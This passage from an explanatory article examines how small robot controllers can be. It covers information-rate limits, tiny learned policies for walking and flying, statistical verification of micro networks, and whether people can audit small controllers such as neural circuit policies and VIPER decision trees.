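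Much of the reduction also comes from requiring only one gait. If the robot had to respond to all 2⁴⁸ readings, the formula would give at least 2.8 × 10¹⁴ hidden units, even with d at zero. That is far below 2⁹⁵ but still impossible to build. The number drops to 65 because a robot that repeats one gait keeps returning to the same few joint angles. One stride lasts 50 control steps, not far from the 63 readings that remained.

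The value of d also reflects the gait. Montúfar and colleagues calculated it by adding up one figure for each of the 63 readings, so a total of 3 means at least 60 readings contributed nothing. For those readings, the recording contained either a single command or several with the same effect. This is expected of a controller that repeats a fixed cycle, and it is little evidence of what six legs could do under other commands.

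The discarded 20% matters most for safety. Montúfar and colleagues regarded the rare readings as noise and chose the cut-off before they saw the test results, but readings outside the 63 made up one step in five of the normal gait, or about two every second. The trained network still gives a command for these readings, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the command is sensible. A stumble or a broken leg would probably produce readings that never appeared in the recording. Handling them would require more rows in the controller's table and, according to the formula, more hidden units. Redundancy in the legs therefore increases the size of the controller if the controller has to use it.

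Montúfar and colleagues do not settle whether controllers of this kind generalise well. The distance covered by the best run in the test also does not show how often the other runs fell short.

### How much a robot must remember

The 65-unit result applies to controllers without memory, which respond only to the current sensor reading. Some tasks require memory. In an example from the preprint, a robot keeps going the first time it detects an obstacle and turns left or right only if it detects the obstacle again. The reading is the same both times, so no controller without memory can do this, whatever its size.

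In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023), Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues look for the least a robot has to remember. They keep the sensors and motors fixed and describe the controller as a set of internal states, each standing for a set of possible histories. Two histories can share a state if the robot never needs to tell them apart. They merge states until any further merger would make the task impossible. They prove that a smallest controller exists and that, under some general conditions, it is unique apart from labelling.

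This is a true minimum, unlike the 65 units, and it applies to both learned and hand-written controllers. It can be much smaller than engineers expect. A mobile robot normally estimates its exact position before deciding where to go, but Sakcak and colleagues point out that some navigation tasks may not require this. However, their minimum is for a stated task, so a robot that remembers only what the task needs may store nothing that would help it notice a fault.

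### The data-rate theorem

Control theory also sets a lower limit on how much a controller has to find out about an unstable robot. Imagine a one-metre pendulum balanced upright, with all its mass at the top. Near vertical, a small lean grows in proportion to e^(λt), where

λ = √(g/l) = √(9.81/1) ≈ 3.13 per second

Suppose that the controller knows the lean only to within a certain range. If it receives no new information, that range grows at the same rate as the lean and doubles every 0.22 seconds (ln 2 divided by λ). One bit, the answer to a yes/no question, can at best cut the range in half. The controller therefore needs at least one bit every 0.22 seconds, or

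R ≥ λ/ln 2 ≈ 4.5 bits per second

According to the data-rate theorem, the lean grows without limit if the controller receives information below a minimum rate (Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and colleagues, 2018, *Exploiting timing information in event-triggered stabilization of linear systems with disturbances*). In a system with several unstable motions, this minimum depends on the sum of their growth rates. A shorter pole falls faster, so it needs more information per second. The cart-pole in the first section, whose lean grows at about 5.2 per second, needs about 7.5 bits per second, whereas four sensor readings sent as 32-bit numbers fifty times a second deliver 6,400.

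According to *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016), the limit applies to any feedback arrangement, whether the sensor transmits at regular intervals or only when something happens. But the timing of a message also counts as information. If a sensor transmits only when the controller's estimate is wrong by a set amount, the controller can infer the size of the error from the message's arrival. With short delays, the messages themselves can carry fewer bits than the theorem requires, because their timing supplies the rest. *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (2019) describes a pendulum with two propellers as an example of an unstable system for event-triggered control.

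The limit is less general for nonlinear robots. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) distinguishes holding a system at one point, keeping it within a set and stabilising it from any starting state. The same formula covers all three in a linear system, but they are fundamentally different problems in a nonlinear one. The figure of 4.5 bits per second therefore applies to a pendulum that is already close to upright, not to one that has to swing itself up.

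### Balancing on one bit

A controller can come close to this limit. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) studies a system in which an error grows by a factor a in each control cycle while random disturbances push it about. It proves that the controller needs a choice of ⌊a⌋ + 1 messages in each cycle, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down, and that this number is enough. For the one-metre pendulum at fifty cycles a second, a is about 1.065, so two possible messages, or one bit per cycle, are enough.

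The method is easy to follow if every disturbance is smaller than some limit B. The controller knows that the error lies between −C and C, and the single bit tells it which side of zero the error is on. It then pushes back by aC/2. In the next cycle the error is at most

C′ = (a/2)C + B

If a is less than 2, this bound on the error settles at B/(1 − a/2), where B is the largest disturbance in a cycle. For the pendulum, that is about 2.1B. If the controller ran so slowly that a was 1.9, the bound would be 20B. The error would still stay bounded, but a robot on a short track might hit the end. Staying within a safety margin can therefore take more information than the theorem's minimum.

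Real disturbances occasionally exceed any limit, so Kostina and colleagues use an occasional bit to indicate whether the error is still within the expected range, instead of which side of zero it is on. If the error is outside that range, the controller stops applying corrections and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the error again. These checks add redundancy to the flow of information, and the controller has room for them because fifty bits per second is well above the minimum of 4.5. The search also adds a second mode of operation to verify, with its own rules.

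### Why the limit does not set a network size

A controller can pass on a lot of information with few parameters. The rule that applies 40 newtons per radian has one parameter, and its command depends on every digit of the angle reading. A weighted sum of the cart-pole's four readings has four parameters, and with suitable weights it can balance the pole near vertical. A network with 5 billion parameters would fail at the same task if it received only two bits per second from the sensors.

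The data-rate theorem does not rule out small controllers. It matters more to designers who want to use fewer sensors or less communication. It also quantifies one benefit of a good body, because only unstable motions raise the minimum data rate. In McGeer's passive walker, small errors die out by themselves, so the minimum rate near its steady gait is zero.

### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a more general limit, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose that a regulator faces D different disturbances and has R different responses, and that for any one response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. Then there are at least D/R different outcomes, whatever rule the regulator follows. To get the same outcome every time, it needs at least as many responses as disturbances.

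Suppose a gripper has to hold objects of eight different widths with the same pressure. If its fingers are rigid and have only two settings, it will produce at least four different pressures. With eight settings, it can produce the same pressure every time. Adding a soft pad to each finger also helps, because the pad squeezes objects of slightly different widths about equally hard. This breaks the assumption that each disturbance leads to a different outcome, so the controller needs fewer responses.

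Ashby connected his law with communication theory, and like the data-rate theorem, it is a limited guide to network size. It concerns the number of responses, and a rule with one parameter can have as many responses as there are sensor readings. But the law does show that a robot needs more variety when a designer adds faults to the list of things it must survive. A six-legged robot that has to keep walking after losing any one leg faces six more disturbances, and the response that works for a missing front leg may not work for a missing middle one. The extra variety has to come either from more responses in the controller or from a body that walks much the same way with five legs as with six.

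## How small have working learned controllers been made?

A weighted sum of four sensor readings can balance a cart-pole, and the same kind of rule can make a simulated humanoid run. Learned controllers for walking and flying have worked with as few as a dozen parameters and as many as a few thousand, while the networks that let a robot work in an unfamiliar kitchen have billions.

### One matrix of weights

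In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained controllers that each consist of a single table of weights. Each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings, so a robot with n readings and p motors needs n × p weights. The training resembles the evolution strategy in the first section. Mania and colleagues also rescaled the sensor readings to comparable ranges, and could not train a humanoid without doing so.

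The researchers tested their method for training linear controllers on six simulated robots. Their best humanoid controllers earned an average reward above 11,500, the highest reported at the time. They repeated the training from 100 random starting points. About 70% of the runs succeeded for each robot except a two-legged walker, for which 20% did. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. Neural networks did better on some robots. On HalfCheetah, the linear controllers reached a reward of 5,024 after ten million simulated steps, while SAC, a common reinforcement learning method that trains networks, reached about 11,500.

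A linear controller may learn behaviour in simulation that a physical robot cannot carry out. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) argue that such controllers either exploit unrealistic behaviour, such as very rapid leg movements, or need carefully designed inputs.

The linear controllers that reached real quadrupeds relied on a hand-designed gait. *Gait Library Synthesis for Quadruped Robots via Augmented Random Search* (2019) describes one that set the path of the feet for each step of the Stoch 2 robot. Paigwar, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains*, extended the approach to slopes and pushes in simulation. The linear controller in *Dynamics and Domain Randomized Gait Modulation with Bezier Curves* (2020) uses 168 weights to turn 12 readings into 14 gait adjustments.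 Its designers chose it because it could run on inexpensive hardware. Weight counts like this one cover only the learned part of a system. In Paigwar and colleagues' system, other software converts each foot path into joint angles and drives the motors, and an auditor would have to read that software too.

Xie and colleagues kept the weighted sum but let the weights change over time. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units and reads only the movement that the robot should copy. From this it produces a matrix K and a set of constants k, and the command is

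a = K s + k + â

where s is the robot's state and â is the joint position in the reference movement. Simulated humanoids performed backflips this way, and a physical four-legged robot with an arm hopped while swinging the arm. The restriction did not make the controllers worse than ordinary networks. For a fixed movement K depends only on time, so an engineer can extract the matrices from the network. Anyone can then read off exactly how strongly each reading affects each joint at a given moment. In simulation the controller updates its commands 30 times a second, so a two-second movement would give an auditor up to 60 matrices to read.

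### Walking without sensors

A legged robot can manage with even fewer numbers if it ignores its sensors. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved each joint with an oscillator:

q(t) = a sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

Here q is the joint's target position, a is the size of its swing, b is the centre of the swing, and φ is its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, and all the joints share these two speeds. A search program sets the numbers by trial and error.

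Across five simulated robots, the oscillators had on average one-seventh as many adjustable parameters as linear controllers and 1/27,000 as many as networks trained with SAC. They performed about as well as networks trained with PPO, another common training method, but not as well as those trained with SAC.

Raffin and colleagues then tried both on a real cat-sized quadruped with springs in its joints. In simulation, SAC reached 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators, with fewer than 25 adjustable numbers, reached 0.55. On the real robot, the oscillators reached 0.36 and SAC only 0.04, because its network had learned jerky, rapid commands. The comparison puts SAC at a disadvantage, because Raffin and colleagues deliberately didn't vary the simulator's physics during training, which engineers usually do to prevent this kind of failure.

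They also broke a sensor in simulation by fixing its output at zero or at a large constant, and SAC's performance fell sharply. The oscillators were unaffected because they read no sensors, although random pushes did disturb them. SAC turned out not to need the broken sensor. When trained with noise on that sensor, it learned to disregard it and became much less sensitive to the fault. An extra sensor can therefore make a robot more fragile unless the controller is trained to handle its failure.

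Other designs keep the oscillators and add feedback. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) describes one called CPG-RL, in which a trained network adjusts the size and frequency of the oscillations. The controller no longer has a tiny parameter count, but the robot can respond to what it senses. Steady walking may be easy for a controller of any size to learn. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) reports deep networks that learned to walk forwards, backwards and sideways on real quadrupeds from a few seconds of examples, helped by the fact that leg movements repeat regularly.

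### Micro Neural Policies

A quadrotor has no steady gait to rely on and crashes without feedback. Cao and colleagues searched for the smallest networks that could fly one, and also tried the cart-pole. They tested 2×2, 4×4, 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32 networks. The quadrotor's state has twelve numbers and its controller commands four rotor thrusts, so a network of width N has N² + 18N + 4 parameters, or 44 for the smallest and 1,604 for the largest.

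Training alternates with statistical verification. The computer starts with a small region of starting states and uses an evolution strategy to improve the network until the network handles a chosen set of cases. It then samples new cases from the region, adds any failures to the training set, and resumes training if there were any. Once the network passes, the computer enlarges the region and repeats the process until it cannot verify a larger one.

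Cao and colleagues compared this with a version of SAC modified to penalise safety violations. They also tried a residual version of each method, in which the network only corrects the commands of a fixed linear controller derived from an approximate model of the robot. The table shows how many of the five network sizes passed verification.

| Training method | Cart-pole, 50 Hz | Cart-pole, 100 Hz | Quadrotor, 50 Hz | Quadrotor, 100 Hz |
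|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual SAC | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Evolution strategy | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Residual evolution strategy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On the cart-pole, even the 19-parameter network passed. On the quadrotor, the plain evolution strategy failed with the 2×2 and 4×4 networks at 50 Hz and with the 2×2 network at 100 Hz. The smallest networks that passed with this strategy had 212 parameters at 50 Hz and 92 at 100 Hz.

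A failed search does not prove that a network is too small for the task. The residual 2×2 controller consists of a 44-parameter network and a linear controller with 48 weights, or 92 numbers. It passed at 50 Hz, but the plain 4×4 network, which also has 92 numbers, did not. Evidently, the arrangement and starting values of the numbers matter as well as the count.

Larger quadrotor networks had a different problem in that their verified operating regions tended to be smaller, as the first section mentioned. Each training trial randomly changes 1,604 weights together and produces one score, so it reveals little about any single weight. This is a limit of the training method. A 32×32 network can do everything an 8×8 network can, since the extra weights can be zero, so a better training method might remove the disadvantage.

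Most of the SAC networks failed the safety test, even though it was easier in one respect because they had to be safe only in the initial region. But SAC trained for about three hours on one processor core, while the evolution strategy used up to 1,000 cores and sometimes needed more than ten hours for the quadrotor. The results therefore don't rule out that reinforcement learning could find small, safe controllers with a similar amount of computing.

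The trained networks need very little hardware. On a microcontroller running at 128 MHz, they used 0.5 to 7.5 kB of permanent memory and at most 304 bytes of working memory. The permanent memory use is consistent with four bytes per parameter plus about half a kilobyte of other data, so shrinking the smallest networks further would save almost nothing. Calculating a command took 10 to 259 microseconds, at most 2.6% of a control cycle. This time varied by less than 25 nanoseconds from one command to the next, because the network performs the same operations whatever its inputs. That consistency makes it easier to prove that commands will arrive on time.

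### Why the verified quadrotor crashed

For the flight tests, Cao and colleagues chose the highest-scoring verified controller for each method and frequency, weighting worst-case performance and the size of the verified region equally. The quadrotor had to fly through a series of points in an indoor cage. The plain evolved controller completed the course, while the residual one crashed at both 50 and 100 Hz. Cao and colleagues did not fly all five residual sizes, so another size might not have crashed.

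On the real cart-pole, the residual controller oscillated slightly at 50 Hz and continuously at 100 Hz. The plain controller held the pole steady at both frequencies.

As the first section noted, Cao and colleagues blame the linear part's poor handling of model error. In a more detailed simulator, with the manufacturer's model of the quadrotor, the error was small and the residual controller beat the plain one. This supports their explanation, but it also means that a second simulator did not reveal the fault either.

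Curcio and colleagues flew a linear controller of this kind by itself on the same type of quadrotor. It completed the course slowly in still air but failed when they turned on a large fan. Since the linear part can fly the real aircraft in good conditions, the crash probably came from combining it with the network. The network learned to correct the errors that the linear part makes in simulation, but the linear part makes different errors on the real aircraft, and the network cannot relearn its corrections there.

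Verification missed this because the random noise it simulated, 5% on the sensors and 1% on the motors, averaged zero, whereas a wrong mass or a weak motor pushes the aircraft the same way in every cycle. The linear controller was also the easiest part to audit, with 48 weights and a mathematical proof of stability for the approximate model, but neither advantage helped when that model was wrong.

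Curcio and colleagues propose the size of a verified region as a measure of whether a controller is ready for real use. They found that controllers from the first stage of training, which had small regions, failed to fly the course in the detailed simulator, while those from the last stage succeeded. But in the later study, the residual controllers had larger regions on average than the plain ones, at 94% of the possible enlargement against 82% at 50 Hz, and the residual controller that was flown crashed. The measure is therefore a poor way to choose between designs, though it may be useful for comparing training stages of the same design.

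### Training small, or shrinking later

Cao and colleagues trained small networks from the start. Engineers can also train a large network and shrink it.

Pruning deletes weights or whole units that seem to contribute little. Deleting single weights leaves zeros scattered through the network, which saves memory only if the software stores them compactly. Deleting whole units shrinks the layers, so a verifier also has fewer units to analyze.

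Quantising keeps every unit but stores each weight less precisely. With one byte per weight instead of four, the weights of the 32×32 quadrotor network would shrink from 6,416 bytes to 1,604. A verifier would still have to handle the same number of units, so quantising helps with memory and energy more than with verification.

Distillation trains a small network to imitate larger ones. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) used it to make a quadrotor flight controller with 2,084 parameters. They generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different masses, sizes and motors, and trained a separate teacher network for each. The teachers were about 55 times larger than the final controller. All 1,000 training runs succeeded, which the researchers attribute partly to the teachers' size. A single student network then learned to imitate all the teachers.

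One learned controller flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining. It recovered after someone hit an aircraft hard enough to tip it past 90 degrees, and it flew one with mixed two- and three-bladed propellers, which its training had not included. On a small quadrotor called the Crazyflie, it followed a figure of eight with an average error of 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a controller trained specially for that aircraft.

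The network adapts using a memory of 16 numbers, which it updates every cycle. Eschmann and colleagues could calculate an aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio quite accurately from these numbers, although they had never trained the network to estimate it. The memory lets one small controller fly many aircraft, but a proof would have to track 16 more numbers over time. Eschmann and colleagues tested the controller widely but did not prove anything about it. They found that delayed velocity readings made some aircraft bob up and down, and that a simulated aircraft with more than twice the thrust-to-weight ratio of any in training flew noticeably off its intended height.

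Distillation needed less computing in this case. Training the teachers took about 34 hours on a laptop and training the student took less than two, whereas the evolution strategy needed a cluster. However, Cao and colleagues obtained a statistical guarantee.

A network with few trained parameters isn't always small. In *RANDPOL*, Liu, Jain and Nguyen (2025) gave the hidden layers fixed random weights and trained only the last layer. The resulting controller walked on a real Unitree Go2 quadruped. Training adjusted only 5,225 of 459,525 parameters, but that total was larger than the 377,241 of the ordinary PPO networks used for comparison. (Both totals appear to include the critic, which the robot doesn't need after training.) The ordinary networks also earned a higher reward in simulation, 31.4 against 21.8. Recording the seed that generated the random layers would describe them compactly,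 but an auditor or verifier would still have to examine every unit.

### Why shrinking a network voids its guarantee

A guarantee applies only to the exact function that was verified. Cao and colleagues warn that pruning, quantising or distilling a controller after verification can change its commands unpredictably and so invalidate the original guarantee.

The capped cart-pole rule from the previous section shows how pruning can do this:

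F = ReLU(40θ + 10) − ReLU(40θ − 10) − 10

If the pole never leaned more than 0.2 radians in the trial runs, the second unit would have output zero throughout, and a pruning program that used only those runs would delete it. The controller would behave the same at small leans, but at 0.5 radians it would command 20 newtons instead of 10, because the deleted unit capped the force. A safety limit that acts only in rare cases can look unnecessary when the trials don't include those cases.

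Rounding causes smaller changes throughout the network. If one byte covers weights between −1 and 1, each weight can be off by up to about 0.004. In a unit with 32 inputs, each as large as 1, the sum can then be off by up to about 0.13, and later layers can pass this error on or amplify it. In a closed loop, the altered command slightly changes the robot's next state, which alters the next command. The rounding error is also the same whenever the robot returns to the same state, so testing with zero-mean random noise is a poor substitute for testing the rounded network.

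The original controller's guarantee doesn't cover the smaller one, even if the smaller one is safe. The simplest remedy is to shrink the controller before verifying it. With the 1% limits that Cao and colleagues use, verification takes 459 fresh simulated runs without a violation, which is little work compared with training. They plan to quantise the network during the search, so that verification covers the version that runs on the chip.

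A proof about the original network still holds for the smaller one if both give exactly the same commands, as they do after merging the 1,000 identical units described in the previous section. It also holds if the proof allowed for any command error up to, say, 0.1 newtons, and shrinking the network provably never changes a command by more than that.

### Seeing, touching and following instructions

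All the controllers with a few thousand parameters or fewer rely on help from other systems. When Curcio and colleagues flew their quadrotor, a motion-capture system measured its position and orientation, and the network received a short list of numbers. Even a small grey camera image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 values, and connecting each of them to 32 units takes 131,104 parameters. Image networks usually reduce this number by reusing the same weights across the image, but they still have to process every pixel.

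Uneven ground also takes larger networks than steady walking. *CADENCE* (2026) describes a learned controller that chooses where a quadruped should put its feet, while a separate, model-based controller moves the legs. The learned controller was trained on ground with up to 40% of the surface missing. It chooses footholds from a one-centimetre grid that extends 18 centimetres from the hip in each direction. Its network has 464,000 parameters, or 99,000 in a version without the record of recent steps and the layers that compare possible footholds.

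NVIDIA's *SONIC* (2025) reports networks of 1.2 million to 42 million parameters for whole-body control of humanoids. The networks learned to reproduce human movements from 700 hours of motion capture. Their performance improved steadily with more computing and more varied data, and they could also copy movements that were not in the training set.

The type of network may have to change too. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) compares ways to build one controller for many different humanoids. Networks that take account of how the joints connect did much better than a plain layered network, the type Cao and colleagues verified.

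| Controller | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillators (Raffin and colleagues) | Walking forwards on a real quadruped | Fewer than 25 |
| Smallest plain network verified at 100 Hz (Cao and colleagues) | Flying a simulated quadrotor | 92 |
| Distilled network (Eschmann and colleagues) | Flying ten real quadrotors | 2,084 |
| *CADENCE* | Choosing footholds on broken ground | 99,000 to 464,000 |
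| *SONIC* | Whole-body humanoid movement | 1.2 million to 42 million |
| π0.7 | Household tasks from images and written instructions | About 5 billion |

The larger entries are sizes that people chose to build, and the minimum for those tasks could be much lower. NVIDIA was testing whether scaling up helps, and its smallest network already had 1.2 million parameters, so its results don't show that a humanoid needs a million parameters to walk. The same caution applies to π0.7 and the even larger ScaleVLA from the first section. Much of their capacity is used for recognising objects and understanding language, which the small controllers don't have to do.

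A robot can also combine large and small networks. *VLN on the Fly* (2026) describes a drone that uses its camera to follow instructions in everyday language. Planning software produces a path, and the 2,084-parameter network from Eschmann and colleagues, used without retraining, turns points along that path into motor commands. SONIC's humanoid controller can likewise take commands from a larger model that processes images and language. The drone's network is small enough to verify, but a proof about it would cover only how well the drone follows the planned path, not whether that path avoids people.

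## Can a person audit a small learned controller?

A controller small enough to read in full may still be hard to audit. An auditor has to predict what the controller will do in a given situation, work out why it gave a particular command, notice situations it doesn't handle, and repair a fault without causing another.

A controller may allow some of these and not others. One of the quadrupeds in the previous section uses weighted sums of 12 readings to set 14 gait adjustments. A person with a calculator can predict one adjustment with 12 multiplications and a sum, and the largest product usually shows which reading mattered most. Repair is harder, because changing a weight changes the command in nearly every situation, including those the robot already handled well.

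A 2×2 cart-pole network takes 14 multiplications per command, and a 32×32 network takes 1,184. At five seconds per multiplication, an auditor would need more than an hour and a half to work out one command from the larger network, enough to control the cart for a fiftieth of a second. A computer can do the arithmetic instantly, but only for the situations the auditor thinks to try.

### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

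The best-known attempt to make a learned controller auditable by making it small is a lane-keeping system for cars. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller with 19 neurons, 32 inputs and 253 connections. There would be 969 connections if every input and neuron fed into every neuron. The design borrows from the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The controller's neurons are recurrent, so they feed back into one another and carry information from one moment to the next.

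A much larger network reduces each camera image to the controller's 32 inputs. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a press release from one of the institutes involved, gives the total for the whole system as 75,000 trainable parameters. Even with ten parameters per connection, the 19-neuron controller would hold only about 3% of them. Yuan (2020), writing for the trade publication Synced, reports that the whole system is still 63 times smaller than a leading convolutional network for the same task.

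The team trained both parts together on many hours of video of people driving around Boston, then tested the system on a real car. When they added noise to the camera images, the new system coped well and the other networks failed, according to IST Austria. One of those networks, a common type of recurrent network called an LSTM, scored best in the passive test, which doesn't involve driving. But Lechner and colleagues found that it drove badly under disturbances, so an auditor shouldn't put much trust in accuracy on recorded data.

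Ramin Hasani, one of the designers, says the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. In an earlier circuit of this family, described in *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), one group of neurons stops an upright pendulum from falling to the left and another stops it from falling to the right. If the pendulum keeps falling to the left, an auditor knows which neurons to examine first.

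This kind of audit covers the steering but not the vision. The 32 inputs are unlabelled learned quantities, and if glare hides a lane marking, the 19 neurons may respond correctly to a wrong description of the road. The team found that the vision network focuses on the kerb and the horizon, which is reassuring but doesn't show what information it extracts from them. *Exploring Latent Pathways* (2024) tries to make the vision part more readable by replacing it with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and can rebuild the image from them. A separate tool varies these numbers to show how each one affects the system.

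### Why a few neurons can be hard to follow

The simplest argument for small networks is that an auditor has fewer neurons to study. But even in a small network, studying neurons one at a time may explain little if several of them together produce one behaviour. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) call this entanglement in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*.

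A neuron's role can also change during a task. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018) describes a worm-based circuit that parks a small rover. The activity of some neurons rose with that of the right-turn neuron in one phase of the manoeuvre and moved against it in another, so any fixed label for such a neuron would be wrong for part of the manoeuvre.

Memory makes a controller even harder to predict, because the same camera image can lead to different commands depending on what came before. Even a single remembered number can be unpredictable in practice. For example, the rule x′ = 4x(1 − x) replaces x with a new value in each cycle. After eight cycles, x is about 0.45 if it started at 0.300 and about 0.72 if it started at 0.301. A controller that keeps a car in its lane is presumably much more predictable than this extreme case, but having few neurons does not guarantee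 that.

Wang and colleagues measured how much individual neurons specialize in small networks. They compared six types of network with similar numbers of neurons on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, running with HalfCheetah, and driving. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the robot's state. Each path through the tree describes a situation, such as a phase of the stride. One of their scores, the mutual information gap, is high if one neuron gives much more information about a situation than any other neuron.

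Neural circuit policies generally did best. On HalfCheetah they scored 0.22, compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for the other types, and describing one of their neurons took an average of 3.9 cases, compared with 5.6 to 6.0 for the others. In the driving task they scored 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.20, although one other type needed slightly fewer cases per neuron. One HalfCheetah neuron was most active when the robot was about to trip or flip forwards, so an engineer could monitor it as a warning.

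Since the networks had similar numbers of neurons, these differences must come from how the neurons connect and respond. That supports the worm-inspired design, but it also shows that small size alone doesn't make a network readable. The evidence has weaknesses. Two designers of neural circuit policies, Hasani and Daniela Rus, were on the team that took the measurements. The scores and the lengths of the explanations come from the same trees, so it isn't surprising that they tend to agree. Each tree also describes a single moment, which leaves out the effects of memory.

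### A tree that a person can read

Decision trees avoid entanglement because only the tests on one route affect a given command. This depth-two tree, hand-written as an example, controls the cart-pole from the first section with pushes of 2 newtons.

| First test: which way does the pole lean? | Second test: is it swinging back faster than 0.25 radians per second? | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Push left |
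| Right | No | Push right |
| Left | Yes | Push right |
| Left | No | Push left |

Suppose the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and is not moving. The answers are "right" and "no", so the tree pushes to the right. After three pushes, the pole is swinging back at 0.28 radians per second. The second answer is now "yes", so the tree pushes to the left, which slows the swing. After about a quarter of a second, the pole is almost vertical.

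An auditor can predict every command in this way and explain it by tracing the route through the tree. A missing case is also easy to find. No test in the tree involves the cart, so nothing stops it from drifting off the end of the track. It has already moved 3.5 centimetres to the right by the time the pole is upright.

When the cart is too far right, a repaired tree has to make the pole lean left before it can bring the cart back, which takes several more tests, including one of the cart's speed. The obvious repair, simply pushing left, would tip the pole to the right, and the tree would then have to drive the cart further right to catch it. Another fault doesn't appear in the tree, and the auditor needs the equations of motion to discover it. A 2-newton push is too weak to bring back a motionless pole that leans more than about 0.22 radians.

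### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

Good decision trees are hard to train directly. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that trains a network first and then extracts a tree from it.

1. Train a network by reinforcement learning. Along with the controller, this must provide an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward if the robot gives command a in state s and then follows the network.
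2. Run the robot under the network, and record each state together with the network's command.
3. Give each recorded state the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the reward expected from following the network and the minimum is over all commands. Draw a new set of examples in which states with a high weight appear more often.
4. Fit a decision tree to these examples with standard software.
5. Run the robot under the new tree. Label each state it reaches with the command that the network would have given there, add these to the records, and return to step 3.
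6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 5 is needed because a tree never copies the network perfectly. If the network always keeps the pole within 0.05 radians of vertical, its records contain no larger leans. A slightly worse tree might let the pole reach 0.1 radians, where its command would be little more than a guess and might increase the lean. Recording the states the tree reaches adds the missing examples, provided the network's commands are good there.

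The weights in step 3 make the tree more accurate where mistakes lose more reward. If the pole is nearly upright, a wrong push might reduce the expected reward from 200 to 199, which gives a weight of 1. Near the limit, a wrong push might lose 150 points. To play the video game Pong perfectly, a VIPER tree needed 769 nodes (counting both tests and endings), while an older method without these weights needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best balance between size and performance, so they could be smaller still.

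Bastani and colleagues also extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in trials, but a proof tool found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle may swing back and forth and miss it. From this case, the researchers identified a region where the tree's command was clearly poor. They added one test at the top of the tree, and a second proof confirmed that it could no longer lose.

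The repair was easy because a new test changes the command only in the states it selects. But software found the missing case, even though a person could read the 31 nodes in a minute.

### When a tree is too large to read

Larger robots need much larger trees. VIPER's tree for HalfCheetah had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Mania and colleagues' linear controllers earned more than either on a simulated robot of the same name. Trees can be clumsy at describing smooth movement because they need many leaves to approximate a single weighted sum.

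A person can still list the tests that led a deep tree to any one command. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this doesn't make the tree interpretable, since people can't carry out the whole calculation themselves. Short programs are also readable, but some methods for learning them need building blocks that a person has carefully designed. Bastani and colleagues note that one such method performed worse than neural networks even on the cart-pole.

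In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) extracted decision trees from networks that control teams of simulated drones. The drones move around a 20×20 grid and exchange messages from a vocabulary of 128 to capture three stationary targets. With a maximum depth of 15, each drone's tree has about 1,800 tests and agrees with its network on 97.9% of decisions. At depth 20, it has about 4,200 tests and agrees on 98.3%. This level of agreement required 50 hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target. With only the drones' raw readings, agreement was 78.2%.

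A proof tool checked 18 properties of a five-drone team, and 16 held, including all five safety properties. The collision probability was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The other two properties failed because the drones captured all three targets only 43.8% of the time, short of the required 50%, and divided up their roles less than required.

Reading all 1,800 tests at one per second would take half an hour per drone, and remembering how they fit together would be much harder. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. These extracts may well help explain a known danger, but they are less useful for finding an unknown one because someone has to decide in advance which parts of the tree are dangerous.

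### Which controller does the proof cover?

A proof about the tree applies to the drones only if they run the tree. If they run the original networks, the 2.1% of decisions on which the tree and network differ may include the ones that cause a crash.

Each drone makes up to 200 decisions per run, so a 2.1% disagreement rate means about four differences. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case limit on the network's failure probability:

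p(network) ≤ p(tree) + Hε

Here H is the number of decisions and ε is the disagreement rate. With their figures the limit is about 4.2, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. Guaranteeing a collision probability below 1% this way would require the tree and the network to differ on no more than about one decision in 29,000.

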